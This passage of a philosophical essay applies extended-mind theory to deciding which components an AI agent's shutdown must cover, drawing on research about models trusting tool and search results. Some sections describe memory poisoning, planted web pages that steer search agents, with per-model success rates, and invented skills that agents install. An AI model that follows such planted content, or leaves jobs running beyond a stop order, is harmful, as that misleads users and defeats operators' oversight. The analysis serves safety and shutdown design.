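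However, complementarity is less useful than parity for deciding what belongs to a system at shutdown. The parity principle at least has the form of a test, but the complementarity principle, as Heersmink explains, does not. If everything that complemented a mind were part of it, the thesis would count far too much of the world as mind, an objection known as cognitive bloat. The airline's booking system would qualify, for example, because it complements the travel agent's model very well by issuing tickets, which the model can't do.

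Sutton expects many uncertain cases and doesn't regard them as a problem. That attitude is sensible for a research programme that aims to describe the various ways people think with objects, but a stop order must either include or exclude each component.

### What threshold would justify a stop?

Under the graded views, the operator has to choose a cut-off. An obvious candidate is enough lookups for the agent to search at every step, but the number available depends on a budget that the developer sets. The operator could instead require high scores on five of Heersmink's eight dimensions, but five would be as arbitrary as the 90% cut-off for reading the memory file.

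Laws often set sharp limits on things that vary by degree. A drink-driving law sets a maximum blood alcohol level, although nobody suddenly becomes drunk at that level. Lawmakers can defend the number with evidence about crashes, without a theory of drunkenness. A threshold for stopping parts of an AI system would need similar evidence about what happens when each part is left running.

An operator could collect some of this evidence in a rehearsal with dummy payments, by stopping the travel agent's harness, leaving one other component running for 24 hours, and counting the orders, messages and restarts that followed. The company could decide in advance to stop any component that produced even one unauthorised order. A single rehearsal might miss rare events, so a component that did nothing for a day could still be unsafe.

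The degree of integration would be a poor substitute for this evidence. The nightly script would score close to zero on information flow, but it can keep buying flights. The loop guard's store is closely integrated with its agent, but it does nothing once the harness has stopped.

A measure of integration might be more helpful for deciding what to stop first. Suppose the travel agent had a loop guard that searched the vector database for an existing booking before it bought a ticket. If the operator cut off the database first, and the guard let unchecked actions through as it did in Khan and Lipizzi's experiment, the agent could start buying the same seat again. The more an agent relies on a store to prevent mistakes, the more important it is to stop the harness before the store. Developers could also design the guard to block any purchase it can't check.

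As with an open interpreter session, the operator may need to save a database that runs inside the harness before shutting the harness down. The operator should block new actions before saving it.

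## Whether models consult and believe their external stores

Even a store fast enough to search at every step makes no difference if the model never searches it or doesn't accept what it finds. Khan and Lipizzi's trip planner, for example, read its store only once per run. The reliability condition requires the thinker to consult the store, and the endorsement condition requires it to accept the contents. Researchers have tested language models on both conditions.

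### What an index makes possible

In *The Library Theorem*, Zachary Mainen compares searching a store with and without an index. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, which Mainen calls a page. Without an index, the model has no information about a page until it reads it, so finding one item among *N* pages can take up to *N* reads, or (*N* + 1)/2 on average if the pages are in random order.

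An index lists which items are on which pages. A large store needs several levels of index, arranged as a tree. If each index page points to *b* others, each one the model reads cuts the number of pages left to search by a factor of *b*. Finding an item among *N* pages therefore takes at most log_*b* *N* reads, rounded up, plus one for the page itself. With 1,000 pages and ten entries per index page, this takes four reads, compared with about 500 on average without an index.

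The gap widens when an agent adds notes as it works. If it adds one page and looks up one page at each step, 1,000 steps could take 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 reads without an index, but at most 4,000 with one.

Mainen applies mathematics from older work on databases to a model's input. He argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system from the model alone, because the files do what a larger input window would do. But the theorem shows only what an index makes possible, and a model might not follow the index.

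### A model that ignored its index

Mainen tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the value that matched a given key. The store had ten items per page, and the model had to call a tool each time it read a page or an index. Each trial ended if the model used 100,000 tokens.

When the values were random strings, the model behaved much as the theorem predicts. With 500 items on 50 pages, it read a median of 21 pages without an index and one with an index. Sorting the pages without indexing them didn't help GPT-4o-mini at this size. The newer GPT-5.4 used the sorting and needed five reads, but it too needed only one with an index. Mainen then shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, which is good evidence that it had been relying on the index.

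The results changed when the store contained one-sentence encyclopaedia facts about subjects such as acetylene, which the model had almost certainly seen in training. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini answered correctly. With a two-level index, it had to open a list of sections, then a list of pages, then the page.

| Contents and index | 100 items | 200 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, two levels | 100% | 95% | 90% |
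| Numbers, two levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Encyclopaedia facts, one level | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Encyclopaedia facts, two levels | 90% | 27% | 43% |

With 200 facts and two levels, 22 of the 30 trials ran out of tokens, and in most trials the model never opened a page of facts. Mainen attributes this to competition from parametric memory. The model could produce a plausible answer from its training, so it did that instead of following the index.

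Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same facts caused little trouble with a one-level index. It also doesn't easily explain the results for numbers. The entry for item 247 was 247, so the model could have answered without looking, yet it read the page every time. The failure apparently occurred only when familiar subject matter was combined with a longer procedure. It may also be limited to weaker models, since Mainen tested GPT-5.4 only on random strings.

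Mainen concludes that an outside store extends a cognitive system only if the store is authoritative. A model that ignores the store because it can already produce an answer is a closed system, and the store adds nothing to it. Smart and colleagues' answer to the redundancy problem also depended on the model using the store.

However, the requirement gives unstable results as a shutdown boundary. GPT-4o-mini's store would be part of the agent when it held random strings and probably not when it held 200 encyclopaedia facts, even though the software and permissions were the same. If one store held both, its status would depend on the query. An operator could see from the logs which past queries the model had looked up, but the next query might be different.

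Mainen advises letting language models build indexes and having ordinary programs follow them. The model then can't skip the search, just as the travel agent's model can't avoid receiving the memory file. An engineer could confirm from the code that the model always gets the relevant entry, but this wouldn't show whether the model accepts it.

### Retrieved text against trained knowledge

Researchers usually test whether a model accepts what it reads by giving it a passage that contradicts its unaided answer. *ClashEval* (2024) found that models differed widely in how often they followed a wrong passage when their own answer was right. Claude Opus did so in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 61%. Both followed the passage about 90% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong.

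Other early studies seemed to contradict each other about whether models rely more on documents or on their training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the researchers set up the conflict between the two in different ways. He tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and paired each question with a false sentence that named someone else.

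In one condition, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the model first answered unaided and then received the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Famous" subjects are the third with the most Wikipedia page views, and "obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest.

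| Model | Sentence first, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so almost every time, but this compliance doesn't show that they endorsed the sentence. The condition with the sentence first is also ambiguous, because a model might treat the sentence as part of the task. The runs in which the model had already given its own answer are better evidence of endorsement.

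Even those runs are limited as evidence of gullibility, because preferring a document to a guess is not gullible. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that would have been wrong anyway.

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, avoided this problem by first checking which of 542 factual questions each model could answer, then giving it a tool result they knew to be right or wrong. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the tool result was wrong, the four instruction-tuned models kept their own correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. They replaced a wrong answer with the tool's correct one in 86.0% to 93.1%. When both answers were wrong, they still repeated the tool's answer about four times in five. Judged by behaviour alone, this is close to automatic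 endorsement.

The tendency isn't limited to small models answering trivia. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports tests in which 14 models received corrupted results from web search, a second language model and a code tool. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. Their written reasoning sometimes contained the correct answer or doubts about the tool's result. A model that writes down the right answer and then gives the tool's wrong one has acted on the result without clearly endorsing it.

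Checking a result also does not always lead an agent to reject it when it is wrong. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports tests of data-analysis agents in which retrying helped when a tool returned a wrong result once. When the errors recurred, agents sometimes adopted the wrong answer even after checking it. Someone who counted checks in the log would therefore overestimate how sceptical these agents were.

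*When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that agents able to call a graph neural network, a program trained on networks of linked items, simply adopted its output. Agents with stronger language models did so more completely, even though they had better alternatives available.

### Human memory is not accepted automatically either

The endorsement condition is modeled on human memory. Otto automatically accepts what he reads in his notebook, as Inga supposedly accepts what she remembers. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues that Inga's memory doesn't work this way. Psychologists have found that people monitor what they recall and sometimes reject it. People judge where a memory probably came from, partly by how detailed it is and how well it fits with other information. They also treat ease of recall as a clue to accuracy. Someone might clearly picture locking the front door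 and then decide that the memory is from yesterday.

People need this monitoring because recall partly reconstructs the past. In some experiments, people who have read a list of words such as "bed", "dream" and "pyjamas" later remember reading "sleep", which was not on it. People also store things they never believed. Michaelian argues that relevance determines what gets stored, and that much of what people store is inaccessible at any given moment. Of the four conditions, he thinks only constant access fits human memory. If ordinary memory fails the other three, they are a poor test of whether a notebook functions as memory.

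Michaelian then tries looser conditions, under which the person must always have the resource, be able to retrieve some of its information, decide whether to accept that information while trusting at least some of it, and store information because it is relevant. Otto still passes, since he decides to accept everything he reads. But Michaelian thinks even these conditions miss the main function of human memory, which is to construct representations of past and possible events, while a notebook preserves what someone wrote. He concludes that external memory is not memory, though he allows that a notebook could still be part of a mind if it performs some other cognitive function.

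Michaelian considers two replies. One is that the conditions were meant for belief, not memory, but he finds it hard to see what they could be conditions for if not memory. The other is that Clark and Chalmers never offered a general account of memory. He answers that they must at least have considered these features central to memory, since they used them to argue that the notebook counts.

Clark's later version of the condition offers a better reply. It requires only that acceptance be "more-or-less" automatic and that an entry get about as much trust as a clear memory. So if Inga sometimes checks her memories, Otto can check his notebook as much as she does and still meet the condition. Michaelian's evidence would then help establish how much checking is normal.

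Clark also accepts that human recall is reconstructive. Terry Dartnall objected that a notebook's fixed text is too unlike biological memory, and Clark answered much as he had answered Adams and Aizawa. He argued that an experimenter might distort someone's memory of a car's colour but not a written note about it, yet the memory and the note would guide the person's answers in the same way.

I think this justifies keeping the condition for people, but the comparison gives a strange result for language models. The small models in Varlamov and colleagues' tests usually abandoned their own correct answers when a tool disagreed, so they trusted the tool much more than their parametric memory. If the condition applied equally inside and outside the model, as parity requires, it would exclude the model's weights sooner than the tool.

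Michaelian's looser condition would not penalise a model for checking its sources. However, almost any source that a model sometimes believed would meet the condition, so it would do little to limit what counts as part of the system.

### Entries that the model never wrote

The requirement of past endorsement fits software even less well, because the model that reads an entry often had no part in writing it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a language model with its own instructions, called the compiler, that reads records of an agent's earlier runs and writes lessons from both successes and failures. Each lesson has a title, a short guideline and a note on when it applies. For successful runs, the compiler also lists the agent's key decisions and the later events that showed they were necessary.

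Whether the agent endorsed such a lesson in the past depends on the choice of core. If the compiler and the agent run on the same weights and the weights are the core, one could argue that the same thinker wrote the lesson and later read it. If the core is a particular run of the agent, a different thinker wrote it. If the compiler and the agent run on different weights, the agent did not endorse the lesson in the past on either view. The lesson's supporting evidence seems more useful than this history, because it gives a reader a reason to accept or reject the lesson whoever wrote it.

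Safety is another reason not to let an agent control its own store. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) recommends that users be able to understand an agent's memories of past events, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, but that the agent not be able to edit them. An operator could easily isolate such a store during a shutdown. But the store might mostly fail the requirement of past endorsement, like the lines that the user and the harness wrote in the travel agent's memory file.

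Attackers can also plant false or harmful entries in a store that an agent will later read, which is called memory poisoning. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a similar worry about people's notebooks, which others can tamper with because they exist in a shared space. People therefore have to guard against deception in a way that they don't with their own memories, and Sterelny took this as a reason not to count such tools as part of the mind.

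Clark agreed that the danger is real but denied that people are so cautious about everything they perceive. In experiments on change blindness, viewers often miss large changes to a film scene. He suggested that such lapses might even support the extended-mind thesis, because they happen where people rely on the world without checking it. By the same reasoning, an agent that accepted a planted entry without question would be more closely integrated with its store than one that rejected it. That may be a reasonable account of reliance, but it would be odd for an attacker's success to help decide what belongs to the agent.

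Keeping the past-endorsement requirement excludes the planted entry from the agent's memory, but it also excludes the user's notes and the compiler's lessons, so an operator can't use it to identify dangerous entries. A record of who or what wrote each entry, and when, would be more useful. If one account had been compromised since Tuesday, the operator could lock everything written from that account since then and leave the rest for investigators to examine.

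### A smaller boundary for a more careful agent

Suppose a company decided that a store belonged to an agent if the model accepted at least 90% of test statements that contradicted its own earlier answers. By Jeripity Venkata's figures, a database about obscure films would belong to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but one about famous films would not. If the company switched models without changing either database, both would belong to the agent under Gemini 2.5 Flash and neither would under DeepSeek V3.

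Instructions affect whether a model relies on an external store at least as much as the choice of model does. Telling all five models to use their own knowledge brought them below the threshold. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, prompting agents to verify results reduced how often they adopted corrupted results from each of the three tools, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Verification clearly improves the agent, but under the parity principle it would also leave less of the external store inside the system's boundary.

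Training can have a similar effect, sometimes with a drawback. Varlamov and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to resist wrong tool results. The model then kept its correct answers in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%. But when its own answer was wrong, it followed correct results 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%. By the endorsement condition, the tool would be less a part of the agent after training, partly because the agent had become worse at using it.

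Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reach a similar conclusion about people who use language models. Because a model's answers can be wrong, a sensible user doesn't accept them automatically, so the model doesn't meet the classical conditions for being part of the user's mind. They call such a model "consulted, not extended". This seems a fair description of good use, but as a shutdown rule it would let a company shorten its list of things to stop by adding a line to the prompt telling the model to doubt its sources.

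A gullible agent's store is probably more dangerous while the agent is running, because a planted instruction is more likely to lead to an action. One could defend the result by arguing that more of such a store should therefore fall within a stop order. But after the agent stops, the danger depends on what reads the store next. Suppose the travel agent's model always asks the user before acting on a note in the memory file, and the user has told it to ignore the line "rebook whenever the fare drops". The model doesn't endorse the line, so by this condition an operator could leave it in place. If the harness then switched to a backup model that followed notes without asking, the rebooking could start again.

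## Search engines and other services shared by many users

The travel agent's memory file serves one user, but thousands of other people and programs also use its search service. Suppose the user also rents a second model from a travel company, and the agent consults it about hotels and visa rules. That model has thousands of other customers too. The user can stop using either service but has no right to switch it off.

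### Outages, changing results and terms of service

The table applies Clark and Chalmers's conditions to both services, with the agent's own model as the core.

| Condition | Search service | Rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Met if the harness searches before every booking and outages are rare | Met if the agent consults it before most hotel bookings |
| Accessibility | Met until the agent reaches a query limit | Met while the account is open and within its limits |
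| Endorsement | Depends on how the agent's model treats results | Depends on how the agent's model treats advice |
| Past endorsement | Not met | Not met |

An hour's outage each month would probably not matter, since Clark and Chalmers allow for short gaps in access. Query limits are more serious, because an agent reaches its limit on the days when it searches most.

Even if the terms of service allow the company to close any account without notice, that right doesn't affect whether the service belongs to the AI system until the company uses it. Similarly, Otto doesn't lose his beliefs merely because someone could steal his notebook.

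Changing results are a bigger obstacle. Otto's entry for the museum stays the same until someone alters it, so it makes sense to ask what he believed before he looked. If a flight costs £180 at nine o'clock and £210 at ten, an agent whose memory included the search service would have changed its belief about the fare without receiving any new information. The travel company might also replace the rented model with a new version under the same name, and the agent's stored opinion of a hotel could change overnight. Treating a search as outside processing, like the code interpreter's multiplication, rather than as a stored belief avoids these problems.

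### Cognitive bloat

Cognitive bloat is the objection that the extended-mind thesis extends the mind too far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, its standard form is that if the sentences in Otto's notebook are among his beliefs, it is hard to see why the sentences in an encyclopedia or on the internet are not, since he can reach those fairly easily too. In Rupert's version, the thesis implies that callers to directory enquiries already know every listed number.

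In "Memento's Revenge", Clark answers that the conditions of reliability, endorsement and access exclude such things from the mind. A book in his home library would not count as part of his mind. Clark does not say which condition it fails, but presumably its owner neither carries it around nor routinely consults it. Mobile access to Google would not count either, because it fails the endorsement condition. Other people usually would not count, though they could in rare cases. Otto's notebook would count, and so would a brain implant that rotates Tetris shapes.

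Clark's stated reason for excluding Google is that people don't automatically accept what they find online. In 1998, he and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled at using them and trusting. An agent that searches at every step and acts on the results fits this exception very well. Clark's reason doesn't apply to such an agent, and the agent would have beliefs about every fare the service could find.

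One could restore the requirement of past endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this requirement, and another that the person made the entry, as Clark and Chalmers's reply to bloat, although they were more hesitant in their 1998 paper. The encyclopedia gives reasons to doubt that either requirement works, partly because a functionalist has no obvious reason to care how someone acquired a belief. Requiring past endorsement would also exclude much of the travel agent's memory file.

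Clark also suggested in *Being There* that an outside resource must be personally tailored to its user. In a footnote to *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert imagines that Otto is a king who orders his subjects to compile a telephone directory for his personal use. Otto still would not know the numbers in it. Tailoring is an even weaker test for search engines, because a service can automatically adjust its results to each user's history.

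A better answer is to count only what the thinker is using at the time. On this reading, which the encyclopedia calls process-oriented, Otto's remembering includes flipping through his notebook but not an encyclopedia he isn't consulting. The travel agent's thinking would include at most the current search, not the billions of pages it could have found. This removes most of the bloat, but it also means giving up the claim that the unread contents of a store are beliefs, which was the main point of Otto's story.

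### How readily agents accept search results

Researchers can now test Clark's reason for excluding Google. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model decided at every step whether to search again or answer. The researchers replaced up to three of the ten search results with false pages that promoted a particular product or service, and counted how often the final answer recommended it.

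| False material | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| One page posing as an official source | 0.0% | 9.1% | 27.3% | 14.2% |
| Three sources that agree | 0.0% | 2.3% | 72.7% | 24.8% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 0.0% | 29.5% | 65.9% | 37.2% |

The models almost never obeyed hidden instructions, but many accepted what looked like evidence. They were more likely to accept it when more distinct sources agreed, but repeating one source did not have this effect, and a page's rank in the results made little difference. The attack exploited the sensible habit of looking for agreement between sources.

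These figures cover only false pages, so they do not quite measure automatic endorsement. A model that accepted every honest result and rejected every false one would score zero while relying heavily on search. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score is still striking, because in Jeripity Venkata's tests the same model usually abandoned its own answer for a false sentence in its input. The tasks differed, and most of the search results here were genuine, but the model may treat a document someone hands it much as Otto treats his notebook, and the open web as Clark expected people to.

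Acceptance also varied with the type of question. In a smaller test, the agents had to decide whether to install a skill, a package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted invented skills in 17 of 18 cases when several sources agreed, although GPT-5.4-mini had recommended the attacker's product in only 0.8% of the main cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead rejected a genuine agent framework, OpenClaw, in eight of ten cases with no false pages. For an operator, installing an invented skill is more serious than recommending a false product, because the skill stays on the laptop after access to the search service ends.

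Such problems can arise without an attack on the agent. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) examines agents that search repeatedly and write long reports, and considers the credible but false material they may come across on the open web. The proposed remedies are a prompt that asks for verification before the research begins and a second agent that revises the report afterwards.

### Pages that anyone can write

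Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, gave an evolutionary basis for the worry that other people can tamper with a notebook. As Clark explains the argument, the parts of a body evolved to cooperate, so the signals between them become clearer over time and need less checking. Outside the body, other creatures often gain by hiding or deceiving. Sterelny therefore draws a firm boundary between people and their tools, however much the tools improve their thinking.

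A search service fits this argument better than a notebook does. To change Otto's notebook, someone has to get hold of it. The attackers Chen and colleagues modelled could only publish pages and get them into the search results. They could not alter the search engine, the agent's instructions or its memory, but their pages would reach every agent that searched for the same thing. The contrast with inner memory is weaker for a language model, because its developer may have trained it on public text that strangers wrote. After training, though, publishing a page no longer changes the weights.

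Clark replied that being open to deception cannot by itself exclude a resource from being part of someone's mind, because an alien who could alter the signals between a person's brain cells could deceive that person about anything. He argued that the test should be the normal level of risk in the thinker's surroundings, and that how much the thinker checks is a good guide to that risk. If Otto discovered that someone was tampering with his notebook and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

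This standard is reasonable for a man with one notebook, but it could make the same search service part of an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash and not part of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even if both agents sent it the same query at the same moment.

Parsell (2006) offers another defence of the extended mind against Sterelny, arguing that guarding against deception need not take any attention. The guards can work below the level of explicit reasoning, or people can build them into their surroundings. For example, the travel agent's harness might discard results from websites less than a month old. The model could then accept the remaining results without checking them, which would meet the endorsement condition. So whether the search service belonged to the agent would depend on which program did the checking, even if the agent rejected the same pages either way.

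### Waiters, accountants and consulted models

Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why one person's mental states could not depend partly on another person. In an unusually close couple, one partner's memory might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. A waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, and a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might play a similar role. The important features are a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, and such relationships might have these only for particular subjects.

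The rented model could meet all three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions for hotels, even if the travel company has instructed it to favour hotels that pay a commission. The travel agent might ask for a quiet room near the station, get a recommendation for a hotel two kilometres away, and book it. The conditions don't exclude an adviser with instructions of its own, such as a waiter who has been told to sell the fish.

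The limit to particular subjects helps a little. The waiter plausibly stores the customer's tastes, but much less plausibly the customer's beliefs about today's fish. Similarly, the rented model might keep a record of the user's preferences and also give advice that serves the travel company. One could call the record part of the agent's memory and the advice an outsider's opinion. But one service provides both, often in the same reply, and an operator can't shut down one without the other.

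The travel agent's own model makes the final choice, but this does not exclude the rented model if Clark's reply to the philosopher Keith Butler is right. Butler argued that outside resources are not part of the mind because control always lies in the brain. Clark replied that the same test, applied inside the head, might leave only the frontal lobes. Long-term memory, for example, makes no final decisions but is still part of the mind.

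Margondai and colleagues prefer to call language models "AI extenders", a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019). Users do not have to automatically endorse what an extender provides. Unlike a notebook, an extender adapts and has abilities of its own, so its users risk losing skills, becoming dependent on it and being manipulated through it. The category describes the rented model well but is too wide to serve as a boundary, because dropping the endorsement condition also removes Clark's reason for excluding Google.

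For shutdown, whether the agent has given the rented model a job matters more. The travel agent might have asked it to watch for a room under £90 and reserve one when it appears. That task would run on the travel company's computers and could continue after the user's laptop was off. The operator would have to cancel it with the travel company, even if the agent had never trusted the model's advice.

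### Services that belong to many minds at once

The conditions don't require a resource to have only one user. Clark considers the objection that beliefs are private, whereas other people can read a notebook. He replies that if scientists found a way for someone else to tap into his stored memories, those memories would still be his. He also mentions that two personalities in one body might share the same childhood memories, and treats this as arguably a case of two persons with one store.

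Under the parity principle, if the search service is part of the travel agent because the agent relies on it and accepts its results, it is also part of every other agent that does the same. The agents remain separate, just as two streets that share a crossing remain two streets. But an operator cannot follow an instruction to stop every part of one agent and leave every part of another running if the two have a part in common.

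People also use these services. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) counts search engines and systems like ChatGPT as components of a person's baseline reasoning, within a shared ecosystem of minds, media and machines. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that AI systems which start by modelling a user's thinking can become part of it if the two adapt to each other over a long period, and that accurately predicting what the user would do is not enough.

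There is evidence that people rely on search engines. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) describes research by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, who found that people who expect to have access to information later may remember where to find it better than the information itself. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the internet can lead people to overestimate what they know unaided. Both findings are compatible with the view that the internet is only a tool. The second may even count against the extended mind, because calling this an overestimate assumes that having access to information is different from knowing it.

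If such services are parts of people's minds, stopping one is a serious matter. Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as morally significant as interfering with their person. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) develop a similar idea for people who use long conversations with AI systems to think. They appeal to cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking without interference, and argue that anyone who disrupts an active reasoning environment owes a justification in proportion to what the disruption cuts off.

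They argue that this holds even if the AI system is only scaffolding and not part of the user's mind, because a person may have built up months of work in it that they cannot easily rebuild elsewhere. Their examples include usage limits, shortened conversation histories, the automatic transfer of sensitive messages to a different model, and OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. They object that the companies making such changes also decide whether the changes count as interference, and that users often have the best evidence about what a system does for them.

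Because the duty depends on proportion, it allows a dangerous service to be stopped quickly, and Bye and Kuhlmann accept that some AI systems seriously harm vulnerable users. A user's account is good evidence of reliance but weaker evidence that the reliance is healthy. The argument is strongest when a service is useful to many people and only one agent that calls it is dangerous. Stopping the service for everyone would then harm other users in a way that a narrower measure could avoid.

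### Services that combine into larger systems

The search service may not have a clear boundary. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, describes how large technology companies link their services. Google's email, search, documents, maps and translation can share models and databases, and each can adapt to information from the others. Schneider calls such a group a proprietary AI megasystem. A hybrid megasystem could form when services from competing companies interact, and no company or government would have the authority to control all of it.

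Schneider argues that people and AI services will join into one or more "global brains", planetary networks that process information and may develop goals of their own. She thinks this could happen within five to ten years and may already have begun. The evidence that linked services would acquire goals is weak. One of her main examples is an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simulated players learned to collect objects in a game of hide-and-seek, a setting very different from email and maps.

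Her "network identification problem" does not depend on that prediction. One app can supply data to several AI networks that use it for different purposes, so the networks overlap, and some of their parts may be secret. Even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. If close interaction were enough to make a service part of the travel agent, the agent would include the search service, the company's maps and email, and whatever those depend on.

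Schneider does not think that using a laptop makes the network part of a person's mind. She is more willing to say so of a brain implant that exchanges information as richly as brain regions do. A person can be part of a larger system, and even be manipulated by it, without the system being part of the person. Likewise, the travel agent may be one small source of queries in a company's network without the network being part of the agent. Stopping the agent would then leave the network almost unchanged.

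### Stopping a service and revoking access

To separate the travel agent from the rented model, either the travel company can stop the model for everyone, or someone can revoke the agent's access, for example by cancelling the key that identifies its requests.

| | Revoking access | Stopping the service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | The user or the travel company | The travel company |
| Travel agent | Gets no more answers | Gets no more answers |
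| Other agents and people | Carry on as before | Lose the service |
| Jobs already accepted | May continue | May end, if they depend on the model |
| Possible way around it | Another key, or another service | Another service |

The travel agent's harness receives an error message whether the rented model has stopped or is still answering thousands of other customers. Clark and Chalmers observed that removing an outside component lowers a system's competence, as removing part of a brain would. Here the loss of competence is the same in both cases, so a principle based only on a resource's function for one thinker gives no way to distinguish them.

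Clark's later version of the parity principle has "for that time" where the 1998 paper has "so we claim", and this change might seem to help with shared services. If a service is part of the agent only while it works on the agent's task, it stops being part of the agent once access ends. An order to stop everything that belonged to the agent would then not require the travel company to stop its model, which is the right result for the company's other customers.

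But the same reasoning makes a shutdown too easy. If the operator cut the connection between the harness and the agent's own model, the task would end, and the memory file, the database and the harness would stop being parts of the agent. The operator could then report that nothing belonging to the agent was still running, even though the rented model's job was still looking for a room under £90.

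Otto keeps his beliefs while his notebook is briefly out of reach, which suggests a longer-lasting connection. By analogy, if the user suspended the agent's key for a weekend to investigate a mistaken booking, the rented model's record of the user's preferences would still be part of the agent. Stopping the agent completely would then require the travel company to shut down that record, and perhaps the model too, even though the agent could no longer use either without its key.

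Neither reading takes account of the other customers, who are the main reason to prefer revoking access. A stop order could do so explicitly by requiring the operator to end the agent's access to each shared service, cancel any of the agent's jobs the service has accepted, and ask the owner to stop the service only if these steps fail or the service itself is causing harm. For example, if attackers had taken over the search service and were sending false pages to thousands of agents, cutting off one agent would achieve little.

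OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o falls between the two. ChatGPT users lost access to the model in 2026, but programs could still call it through the developer API.

Revoking access also requires a way to identify whose access to revoke, which Anthropic lacked when it withdrew two models from everyone. The travel agent's operator can prepare by giving the agent its own key for each service. If the agent shares a key with the user's phone, cancelling that key will cut off the user too. A public search service may not need a key, in which case the operator would have to block the connection from the laptop.

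## Ada, an agent whose identity is kept in files

The travel agent shares its search service and rented model with thousands of other users. Other agents depend on files that nobody else uses, and those files contain most of what distinguishes them from the underlying model. *Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) describes one such agent, Ada, a research assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Ada's values, tone of voice and memories of earlier sessions are stored outside the model's weights, and its harness adds them to the model's input at each call. If the operator stops the model but keeps the files, it is hard to say what has happened to Ada.

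### How the files reach the model

The main file, called the Card, is about 4,200 tokens long. It contains a fixed sentence about Ada's commitments, eleven values with the ways each can go wrong, a description of Ada's voice, and six replies copied word for word from real sessions. It also has rules for reasoning, disagreeing, using tools and referring problems to someone else.

Suppose a user asks Ada what persists from one session to the next, which is one of Tanner's test questions.

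1. The harness puts the Card into the model's input as standing instructions.
2. It searches a store of notes from earlier sessions and adds the relevant ones.
3. It adds a compressed version of Ada's identity close to the point where the reply will begin, because Tanner expects text there to have the most influence.
4. Claude Sonnet receives all this with the question and outputs a reply.
5. The harness checks how long the conversation has become. A long one triggers test questions, which are meant to reveal whether the model still answers like Ada.

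The model retains nothing afterwards, so the harness must reassemble the input for the next message. Tanner calls the design "model-agnostic" because it doesn't change the weights, but tested it only on Claude Sonnet.

### What the Card changes

Tanner asked the model the same seven questions with and without the Card. The replies averaged 4.67 out of 5 with it and 2.50 without it. Tanner describes the scoring as double-blind but also rated the replies, and someone who knows Ada's style could probably guess which ones were written with the Card.

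First words are less open to this problem because counting them takes no judgement. The table gives the most common first word for four of the questions.

| Question | With the Card | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that you have a persistent identity | "I" (78%) | "This" (94%) |
| What are you working on and thinking about? | "sets" (94%) | "I" (100%) |
| What is the most uncertain thing you believe? | "That's" (72%) | "I" (90%) |
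| What persists from session to session? | "This" (70%) | "This" (100%) |

The word "sets" begins a stage direction in which Ada sets down the thread it was following. In a larger sample of 200 replies to that question, the model gave 55 different openings with the Card and only one without it. Tanner takes the 55 openings as a sign of rich behaviour, but if nearly all of them began with the same stage direction, many were probably variations on it.

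Tanner also measures how far apart two sets of replies are. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of each opening in the two sets, and *M* is their average, the distance is

*d* = √(½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*)).

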